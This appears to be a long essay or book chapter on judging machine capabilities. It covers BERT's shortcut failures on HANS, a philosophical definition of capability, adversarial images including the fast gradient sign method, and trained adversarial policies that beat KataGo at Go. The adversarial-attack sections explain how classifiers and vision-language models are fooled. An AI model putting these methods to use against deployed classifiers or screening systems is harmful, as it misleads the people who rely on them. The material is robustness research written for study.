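None of the swapped pairs were built to teach prepositional phrases or relative clauses, yet BERT improved greatly on both. A thousand examples of something else could hardly have taught it how relative clauses work, so BERT more likely already had this information and began to use it. An earlier study by Yoav Goldberg also suggests this, because BERT did well at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. When Min and colleagues instead added pairs of scrambled sentences with random labels, BERT did not reliably improve.

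The repair was much less successful elsewhere. Min and colleagues concluded that BERT may have lacked the grammar needed for passives, and that fixing those would probably take many more examples. So BERT's low score on HANS seems to have reflected both a capacity it had but didn't use and another it may not have had.

The improvement was also partly offset by new errors on pairs that BERT used to get right. On the word-overlap pairs, accuracy rose from 28 to 73 percent where the shortcut was wrong but fell from 96 to 77 percent where it was right, so the average of the two rose by only 13 points. BERT now labeled more hypotheses as not following from the premise, including some that did follow.

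Whether an unused capacity counts as a capability depends on the definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By that standard, BERT's ability to reject swapped sentences was absent, because training brought it out. But this puts BERT in the same category as a model that has never learned what a subject is. Such a model would need many more than the 405 examples that were enough to bring BERT to 100 percent on the swapped pairs.

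Some much larger models later did better on HANS. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning it on the task. Where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, GPT-4 got 100 percent of the word-overlap pairs right, 73.5 percent of the subsequence pairs and 80 percent of the constituent pairs. But when the prompt included three solved examples, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters got under 4 percent of each kind right, much like BERT.

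Fine-tuning on data that fit more than one rule can still teach a model a rule its trainers did not intend. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama model trained on pairs of numbers such as 8 and 12, with 10 as the answer. The rule could be to add 2 to the first number or to subtract 2 from the second. Every training example fitted both, so the data did not show which rule was intended. For a test item such as 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. On items like this, the model followed the first rule about 65 percent of the time and the second about 35 percent.

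### The judge of Ming vases

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, gave AI evaluation its definition of a capability as what a system would reliably do if it "tried". BERT's success at MNLI is one of the paper's main examples. The paper also uses an imaginary man called Kevin, who says he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries, to develop the definition.

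To test Kevin, someone has to choose some vases and find out which are genuine. They also have to set background conditions, such as how bright the room is, how long he may look and whether he may pick the vases up. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin count the prompt, the procedure for choosing each word and any filter on the output as background conditions. They identify the model itself with its design and the numerical settings it acquired in training.

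On this view, the 100 versions of BERT are 100 different models, and one may have a capability that another lacks. The BERT that Min and colleagues repaired is also a new model. But Harding and Sharadin accept that if a little further training brings out an ability, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. This position fits what happened with relative clauses better than a rule that a model lacks any ability it needs further training to show.

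They set three requirements for a definition of capability, the first of which is reliability. Like Kenny's darts player, Kevin might succeed once by luck, so he has to judge a range of vases correctly. How reliable a model must be depends on the capability, and for a harmful capability even one success may be a concern.

A definition must also separate competence from performance, since Kevin does not lose his ability when someone dims the lights.

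A definition with only these two requirements would credit a model with a capability if the model reliably succeeded under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers use something like this definition. But suppose the forgeries in Kevin's test all happen to be in worse condition than the genuine vases, and he sorts the vases by condition. He could get every one right under good light and still be unable to detect a well-preserved forgery. The third requirement, non-coincidence, therefore rules out success that the model achieved by doing something else that happened to give the same answers.

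Memorisation can produce the same result. Kevin may have seen all the vases before and remembered which were genuine. Harding and Sharadin cite Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect. Its correct answers to those questions were therefore poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

Someone who uses a simple rule can still have a capability. If every forgery were in bad condition and no Ming vase were, Kevin could detect forgeries by looking for cracks and chips. His success is a coincidence only because there could be a vase that his rule gets wrong. HANS contains such cases for BERT, in the form of sentence pairs for which judging inference by shared words gives the wrong answer.

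Harding and Sharadin say that the three shortcuts largely explain BERT's high scores on ordinary tests, and so compare it directly with Kevin. This goes too far, because the strict shortcuts apply to so few MNLI pairs. BERT is more like a judge who calls every chipped vase a forgery and assesses the others by a method nobody has examined. His mistakes with chipped vases are a good reason to examine that method, but they don't prove that it is equally bad.

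### When an output counts as an attempt

The condition about trying is meant to exclude coincidences. A language model may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense, so Harding and Sharadin replace this condition with one about how best to explain the model's output.

They first fix how to test the capability and what counts as success. The model can then do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across the test items: if the output is best explained as directed at doing X, the model succeeds at X.

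A good explanation of an output should also predict what the output would have been if the input had been different. This gives Harding and Sharadin a practical test. A model's output is directed at X if it changes when the input changes in ways that matter to X, and stays the same when the input changes in other ways.

In their example, someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34".

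Now suppose the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is. The model again answers 57, but changing 23 to 24 doesn't affect its answer. Changing the 57 in the instruction does, so the better explanation is that the model is repeating the number it was told to output.

The prompt might instead ask the model to answer any question with a random number between 50 and 60, and the model might happen to output 57. This time, replacing the plus sign with "plus" is likely to change the answer, which wouldn't happen if the model were adding. The answer is right in both cases, but it isn't evidence that the model can add.

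Harding and Sharadin's test also applies to BERT. BERT correctly accepts that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". Swapping the actor and the judge in the premise is a relevant change because the hypothesis no longer follows, but BERT's answer stays the same. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT got essentially all pairs like the original right and essentially all pairs like the altered one wrong. By Harding and Sharadin's test, even its correct answers to such pairs are not attempts at inference.

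An output can be an attempt and still be wrong. A model that adds but sometimes slips when it carries a digit will usually change its answer when the numbers change and keep it when only the wording does. It is harder to say what a model is doing if it never carries, and so answers 52 to 27 + 35 and 53 to 28 + 35, however the question is worded. These answers pass the test for attempts at addition, but they are better explained as correct answers to a different problem, adding each column without carrying. The same difficulty arises with Burge's patient, who can be described as wrong about arthritis or right about tharthritis.

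Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce exactly the same behaviour under all conditions. They add that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves the tester with few irrelevant changes to make. They suggest that testers may sometimes need to look inside the model and alter its internal states to see what it is computing.

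### Counting only the attempts

Harding and Sharadin turn their definition into a procedure for evaluating models. The tester collects many test items and runs them under several sets of background conditions. Using a criterion chosen in advance, the tester decides whether each output was an attempt, discards those that weren't, and counts successes among the attempts. If the model reliably succeeds on its attempts under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

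Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 sums. 680 of the outputs are correct answers, and another 20 are wrong but still count as attempts. The other 300 include refusals, replies on other subjects and numbers that stay the same whatever the sum is. Suppose none of these is correct. The model scores 97 percent if the tester divides the 680 correct answers by the 700 attempts, and 68 percent if they divide by all 1,000 sums.

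Both figures are correct. The 97 percent is evidence that the model can add, and is the figure that matters for Harding and Sharadin's definition. But someone who uses the model to add up invoices will get the right total 68 percent of the time, and knowing that the model wasn't trying on most of the others won't help them much. Harding and Sharadin agree that people often want to know how frequently a model will do something, and they recommend also reporting how often it tries.

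A tester can improve a score by reclassifying failures. If the tester in this example decided that the 20 wrong sums were not attempts either, the model would score 100 percent. A company that wanted to advertise its model's arithmetic would have a reason to do this, and so would a researcher who was sure that the model could add.

The procedure offers some protection because the tester has to choose the test for attempts in advance and apply it to right answers as well as wrong ones. This is why BERT loses credit for its correct answers about actors and judges. But someone still has to decide which changes are relevant, and a tester who already knew where the model failed could choose a test that excluded those items.

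Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about a model's ability when it attempts only a very narrow range of items. The more items it attempts, the better the evidence. Suppose that with a different prompt the same model attempted 990 of the 1,000 sums and got 940 right. Its success rate on attempts would fall to 95 percent, but the result would be much better evidence that it can add, because it would have skipped only 10 sums.

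The warning is especially important for BERT. If BERT responded to grammar in only a few HANS pairs and got nearly all of those right, someone following the procedure could conclude that it was good at inference. Harding and Sharadin do not say how many attempts are enough. Saying that a model succeeds on all of its attempts is also uninformative if it makes none.

They discuss that last problem with a model whose training has completely stopped it from trying to produce hate speech. The model may be such that it would produce hate speech if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it is able to. One remedy they borrow from the philosophy of human action is to require that a suitable action be practically available to the model, which roughly means that the model has a real chance of producing such an output.

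Testers sometimes have direct evidence of whether a model attempted a task. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, found that scores on their test levelled off at around 0.5, and wondered whether models were refusing to engage with moral theories that their training had taught them to oppose. They read the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote before its answers and found that the model was attempting the task. It lost points for mechanical reasons, so discarding its low-scoring answers as refusals would have been a mistake.

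Another approach is to look for consistent results across groups of similar items rather than draw conclusions from single failures. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) proposes this because a model may miss an item due to an unlucky output, an ambiguous question or a scoring program that misreads its answer. HANS already allowed this approach because each template had 1,000 pairs, and an unlucky output might explain one wrong answer but not a thousand.

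### What an adversarial test can disprove

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires a model to succeed under only one set of background conditions. By that definition, a model can add if it adds well when prompted to work step by step, even if it fails when asked for an immediate answer. So an adversarial prompt that makes the model fail does not disprove the capability. The prompt may only mask the capability or get the model to do something else.

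They conclude that it would be fairer to compare models using the best prompt for each than to give every model the same one. The same prompt may suit one model and handicap another, just as a dim room might be worse for Kevin than for a rival with better eyesight. The condition about attempts is meant to rule out prompts that help too much. If a prompt contained the answer, for instance, the model might succeed only by copying it, and that would not be an attempt at the task.

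Under the definition, a model can fail with many prompts and still have the capability, but there must be a single set of conditions under which its attempts reliably succeed across the whole range of items. GPT-4's results on HANS show why the conditions must stay the same across items. On pairs where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, Yuan and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step, without solved examples, raised its score on the constituent pairs from 80 to 94 percent but lowered its score on the subsequence pairs from 73.5 to 61.3 percent. A tester who reported the better score for each type would be combining results that GPT-4 did not achieve together with either prompt.

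HANS consists of new items rather than new prompts, so BERT's failures are harder to excuse than failures caused by odd wording. Whether they count also depends on what the model is for. When testing for attempts, Harding and Sharadin allow only changes that fit the setting where the model will be used. If it will only receive questions in English, its response to a question in Finnish is irrelevant.

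They therefore distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular setting. If Kevin has memorised every vase an auction house will ever show him, he can do his job there, although he lacks the general ability to detect forgeries.

Pairs contradicting the three shortcuts that HANS tests made up less than 0.1 percent of the MNLI training data. If BERT only had to judge sentences like those in MNLI, its failures on HANS would matter little. But suppose a law firm used it to check whether summaries of contracts follow from the contracts. A summary that changed "The tenant owes the landlord" to "The landlord owes the tenant" would use the same words, and a version of BERT that had learned the word-overlap shortcut would probably accept it.

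The firm would need to know how often such sentences appear and whether anyone has a reason to write them deliberately. Someone who knew about the shortcut could slip a reversed sentence into a summary because the checker would probably miss it. Pairs like those in HANS would then be part of the model's ordinary work, and its failures on them would count against even the narrower claim that it can check this firm's contracts.

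## Image classifiers fooled by small changes to pixels

An image classifier is a program that labels a picture from a fixed list of labels, such as "panda" or "school bus". By 2014 the best classifiers did very well on ordinary photographs, but researchers had found that they could make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial image. Adversarial images hardly ever arise unless someone makes them on purpose, whereas anyone might write the sentences in HANS, which exposed BERT's shortcuts.

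### How to make an adversarial image

A computer stores a picture as a long list of numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can work out, for each number, whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error. The attacker then moves every number by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call this the fast gradient sign method and write the change as

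η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the list of numbers for the original picture, y is its correct label, and θ is the set of numerical settings the classifier learned in training. The cost, J, measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The gradient, ∇ₓ J, lists how quickly the cost would rise as each number in x rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, and ε is the size of the step. Adding η to x gives the adversarial image.

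In the paper's best-known example, x was a photograph of a panda and the classifier was a network called GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet labelled the panda a gibbon when ε was 0.007, roughly the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small steps matter by considering a simpler classifier, which multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the picture has n numbers, the weights have an average size of m, and every number moves by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. The total then rises by εmn. If a picture has 150,000 numbers, ε is 0.007 and m is 0.01, the total rises by 10.5, although a typical number contributes only 0.00007. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. They argued that large networks behave enough like this sum for the same attack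 to work.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also describes attacks on networks that read handwritten digits. These attacks made larger changes to the pixels, but people could still read the digits easily. One network got 89.4 percent of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. Including adversarial images in the training lowered the error rate on such images to 17.9 percent.

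### Did the classifier ever recognise pandas?

Goodfellow and colleagues took results like these to suggest that classifiers, even those with excellent test scores, "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of fake housefronts that looks real from the road. On this reading, GoogLeNet had only a rule that labelled ordinary photographs correctly and failed on other images, so it never recognised pandas.

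*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes instead that classifiers rely on patterns that do predict the label but that people do not see. Classifiers with different designs or training pictures could learn the same patterns, which would explain why an image made to fool one often fools others.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as how furry it looks. Suppose there are two labels, and y is +1 for one and −1 for the other. After f is shifted so that its average is zero, the feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over ordinary pictures is above zero. It is robust if the average of y · f(x) stays above zero even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each picture. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not,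 so it doesn't favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a new label at random for each training picture. They then altered each picture's pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it the new label, so that a dog might be classified as a ship. To a person, the photographs looked mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their proper labels. It got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent for a classifier trained on the original set and 10 percent for guessing.

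The new classifier could hardly have learned what ships look like from visible shapes, because the pictures labelled "ship" showed all kinds of things, including dogs and frogs. The alterations might have carried a little visible information, though, and Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the score could come from this. A second version of the experiment addresses this problem by making the new label depend on the old one, so that, for example, every dog became a ship. A classifier that learned from visible shapes would then call ordinary dogs ships, but the one that Ilyas and colleagues trained still classified 43.7 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. On a selection of classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, accuracy was 87.9 percent in the first version and 64.4 percent in the second, compared with 96.6 percent after normal training.

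They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a classifier that resisted attacks. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a fairly resistant classifier, so the weakness depends partly on what the pictures contain and not only on how the classifier learns.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial images can have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran made some that taught a new classifier nothing useful, so at least some attacks simply exploit flaws. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are really useful, because researchers extracted them from classifiers trained on labelled pictures. Such patterns may help with that kind of training but little else.

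If the patterns do predict the label, the classifier resembles Harding and Sharadin's vase judge in a world where cracks are a reliable sign of forgery. But a forger who learns the judge's method can make forgeries without cracks, just as an attacker can add the pattern for "gibbon" to an image of a panda.

### How well current models resist attack

Researchers have spent years training classifiers to resist such attacks. According to Ilyas and colleagues, resistance is likely to reduce accuracy, because the classifier has to give up fragile patterns that help with ordinary photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) examines this loss using RobustBench, a public ranking of resistant classifiers that includes 30 for ImageNet.

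*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of seventeen RobustBench classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 255. One classifier got 75 percent of the unaltered photographs right but only 53.6 percent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Eleven of the seventeen scored between 39 and 54 percent under AutoAttack, and the other six did at least as well against a similar attack. These scores are much better than those of ordinary classifiers, which have almost no resistance, but the tested classifiers still make many errors on pictures that look unchanged or nearly so.

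Chatbots that accept pictures have the same weakness. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that current models are still vulnerable to an attack computed only from the component that processes the image. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which neither sharper input pictures nor a bigger language model improved resistance to attack.

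### Can the same pictures fool people?

People seem immune to these attacks, but the comparison is uneven because an attacker computes the changes from a copy of the classifier and has no such copy of a person's brain.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, got around this by making changes that fooled ten classifiers at once. They also added a layer to each classifier that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The changes shifted pixel values by up to 40 steps out of 255, which was enough to notice, though a person with time to look would still see a cat as a cat. Then 38 people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

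People made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with the originals. To check whether this was just because noise makes any picture harder to see, the experiment also included pictures with the same changes added upside down. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the true adversarial version than with the flipped one. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the classifiers. More than half the time, they chose the label the changes were designed to produce.

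People with no time limit generally gave the right label, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found a slight effect even then. People saw two versions of the same picture and were asked, for example, which was more like a cat. With changes as small as 2 steps, they favoured the version that the classifiers favoured, though across all the sizes tested they did so only a few percentage points more often than chance. People therefore seem to be sensitive to some of the same patterns as classifiers, but those patterns rarely determine what they see.

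Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, considered how classifiers are limited by having to pick a label from a list, even for a meaningless pattern that a person could just call "orange stripes". They showed people 48 such patterns and asked which of two labels a classifier had chosen. People picked the right one 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. As Zhou and Firestone point out, people can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but a classifier has no label for something that only looks like a dog.

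Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that agreement between people and the classifier was weak. When Zhou and Firestone let people choose from all 48 labels, people matched the classifier about 10 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent expected by chance. None of the 335 people matched it on half of the pictures. Dujmović and colleagues then chose wrong labels that were harder to rule out. For an orange curve that the classifier called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement on ten such pictures was 28.5 percent, compared with 25 percent expected by chance, although the classifier was more than 99 percent confident in its labels even with all the alternatives available to it. People had apparently been using colour and rough shape to eliminate unlikely answers.

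Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered picture of a panda, even with only two labels to choose from. But they added that the reason may be the limits of our eyes and screens, not how we recognise animals.

### Fair comparison

Firestone generalized this point in 2020, arguing that researchers should make sure both sides face similar constraints before concluding that one lacks a competence. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats. This suggests that they expect things to fall and just have poor control of their hands.

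Sometimes a difference in performance remains after researchers remove the obstacle. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so one team tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the capacity for grammar and not just the right vocal tract.

Experimenters can impose a human limit on machines, as with the blurring layer, or a machine's limit on people, as with the fixed list of labels. Where neither is possible, Firestone recommends giving each side a task that suits it. For example, people can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops suddenly. Researchers who had selected such patches using people found that classifiers' accuracy declined gradually on them, and some inferred that machine vision works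 in a fundamentally different way. When another team selected patches using classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy dropped suddenly too.

Firestone also describes a machine failure that such adjustments don't explain. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to tell whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all of them did little or no better than chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Poor human eyesight can't explain why people did better, and people and networks had the same two labels. Firestone concludes that networks of this type lacked the competence. Saying what they were missing would be a further step. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn that visual reasoning tasks might not require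 feedback connections, although some researchers had thought they did.

A comparison can also be unfair because it idealises people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the name "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. People make many mistakes on such tests too, as the online workers who took HANS did.

### What a prompt can fail to bring out

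Millière and Rathkopf apply similar reasoning to language models and name two forms of human-centred bias. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that failure on a test always means the system lacks the competence, when something else may have caused the failure. Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a system isn't really competent if it succeeds by a method that people don't use.

In one study cited as an example of auxiliary oversight, people beat language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few solved examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

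In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) studied the gap between a model's probabilities and its answers to questions, which Hu and Frank also found. For example, a tester can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and either check whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" or ask it which word is most likely to come next.

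Hu and Levy compared prompting with direct measurement of a model's probabilities in six models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 families, using tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Direct measurement generally did as well or better. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. They conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a rule of grammar. Outsiders cannot always check the probabilities, because companies may not release them. OpenAI withdrew access to them for one model two days before a conference accepted the paper.

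These models are old, and newer ones may be better at answering such questions. Where a gap remains between a model's probabilities and its answers, it excuses only some failures. A linguist who wants to know whether a model has learned verb agreement should look at the probabilities. But a student who asks a chatbot to correct an essay sees only its answers, so if those are wrong, the chatbot has failed at the task she gave it.

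### Could these arguments excuse any failure?

An obstacle is a credible excuse for a system's failure only if the system succeeds once the obstacle is removed, and the help given must not supply the ability being tested. Otherwise, someone determined to defend a system could always suggest an obstacle. They could say that a pocket calculator has a talent for poetry, masked by its lack of letters. But the calculator would still write nothing if it were given letters, and any further help that made it write poems would be supplying the talent.

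Examining a system's internals can also help show whether interference, rather than a missing capability, caused its errors. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained on a type of addition. The networks had already formed a general method, but memorised answers interfered with it until later training removed them. Researchers could identify both the method and the interference inside the networks, so they had evidence beyond the wrong answers that interference caused the errors.

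Millière and Rathkopf excuse a failure only if it comes from something other than what explains the system's successes. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the panda error doesn't meet this condition, because attackers exploit the same patterns that help the classifier label ordinary photographs correctly. Their account defends the classifier's right answers well, since it would be chauvinism to dismiss a pattern only because people can't see it. But it also makes the wrong answers part of the same competence. The error would be easier to excuse if the attack exploited a plain flaw, as Nakkiran's does.

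The experiments on people also give some reason to excuse classifiers' errors, since comparing a classifier with a person is unfair when the person's screen may not display the change. But when the change is visible and there is time to look, people usually keep to the right label and ordinary classifiers often do not. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain may make people more resistant, or that people may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that nobody yet knows how to compute.

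The evidence supports saying that a good classifier can recognise pandas in unaltered photographs. That is enough for sorting holiday pictures, and it may be enough for some street cameras, because a small rotation or change of size usually undoes an attack like the one on the panda. Other attacks are harder to undo. Zhou and Firestone describe one that adds a texture to an orange so that a classifier labels it a power drill from many angles, and this attack also works on printed objects. An airport that used a classifier to screen baggage would have to expect some passengers to try to fool it, so accuracy on unaltered photographs would not be enough to show that the classifier could do the job.

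## Superhuman Go programs beaten by a weak opponent

In 2022, researchers found an easy way to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The best Go programs learned by playing millions of games against themselves, and this training might be expected to remove any such weakness, because every opponent in Go is trying to win, while most people who show a photograph to an image classifier aren't trying to fool it.

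### Capture and safety

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the grid lines. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is removed from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

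A group can be safe even when enemy stones surround it. If a black group encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, White has to fill both to capture it. But most rules forbid a move that leaves a stone without liberties unless it captures something, and filling one eye captures nothing while the other is open. White can therefore never fill either eye, and players call the group alive.

A group without two eyes may survive by connecting to a living group or by capturing some surrounding stones before its own liberties run out. A group that its owner can no longer save is dead, even while it remains on the board.

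### Training an opponent for KataGo

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Its neural network takes a position and produces a list of promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries those moves and the likely replies, using the network to assess the resulting positions. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo played like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it searched with more than 128 visits. They then trained an attacker with a similar design by having it play against a copy of KataGo that never changed. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used the copy's network to predict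 KataGo's replies.

At first the attacker played at random and would have lost every game against a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved. Later they also gave KataGo more search.

Their first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained a few of the attacker's stones. Human players would normally agree to remove those stones as dead. KataGo had trained under the computer rules, so the loss was genuine, but it is weak evidence of how well the program judges positions. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing in such situations, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

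The researchers repeated the training against the corrected KataGo and got an attacker with a different strategy. This attacker trained on about one million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, and used about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's training.

### How the trap works

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 90 percent before the tenth move. At move 20 the attacker began a small square of stones that any good player would have considered dead, and KataGo's stones gradually surrounded it. From move 74, the attacker slowly built a wall around KataGo's stones, which now formed a closed loop with the attacker's stones both inside and outside.

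Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop and won easily. Wang and colleagues thought that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found a move to save it. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the whole group. In games like this, it usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

More search made the attack less successful but did not stop it:

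| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, each at the last point where it could still have won. With a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

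### Why KataGo misjudges loops

Wu suspects that KataGo counts the same liberties more than once. The network passes information about a group from point to point. If the group forms a loop, that information can come back to where it started, and the network may count those liberties again. The group then appears to have many more liberties than it has.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the idea that the loop itself causes the mistake. They broke a loop by changing the colour of a single stone, in a position where the change affected neither which groups were safe nor what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. A judgement of the groups' safety should change only if their safety does, so these evaluations fail the kind of test that Harding and Sharadin use to identify attempts.

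The exact mechanism is less certain. The online post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* objects that KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it, so miscounting can't fully explain the failure. Wu replied that KataGo fails specifically when there is a large loop, as his explanation predicts. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he adds that a common rule of thumb for telling real eyes from false ones also fails for loops, and that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

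Loops are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo had few chances to learn about them. But *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) explains that a player can reliably create them with a simple strategy.

### Amateurs on both sides

The attacker is a poor Go player. One of its creators, a novice, beat it. It played over 2,300 online games against the public and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at some disadvantage because it planned as if its human opponents were KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much.

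People can also use the attacker's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied its games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on a Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. In Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, Pelrine says the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

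Other Go programs have the same weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. *Human games* reports that Pelrine, using the method by hand, won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other people have used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

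### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began having KataGo play some of its training games from positions with loops, at first 0.08 percent of games. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by capturing loops.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated between training the attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer might not have had the weakness if the old type of network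 had caused it.

The table shows how often new attackers beat each repaired program, in percent. A dash means that the result is not given here.

| Program and attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023: loop | – | 65 | 27 |
| KataGo, December 2023: gift | 91 | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024: larger loop | – | 75 | 56 |
| After nine rounds: final attacker | – | 59 | 42 |
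| After nine rounds: separately trained attacker | 81 | 4 | – |
| Vision transformer: loop | – | – | 78 |

In the gift attack, which does not use loops, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids.

The two repairs that added attacks to the training mostly protected the programs against those attacks, but all three repairs failed against newly trained attackers. Training most of the new attackers took between 5 and 26 percent of the computing power used to train the program they beat. The vision transformer's attacker, however, had more than four times as much training as the transformer. The nine rounds also appear to have weakened the program's ordinary play somewhat, since the repaired program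 lost 66 percent of its games against the unrepaired KataGo from 2022.

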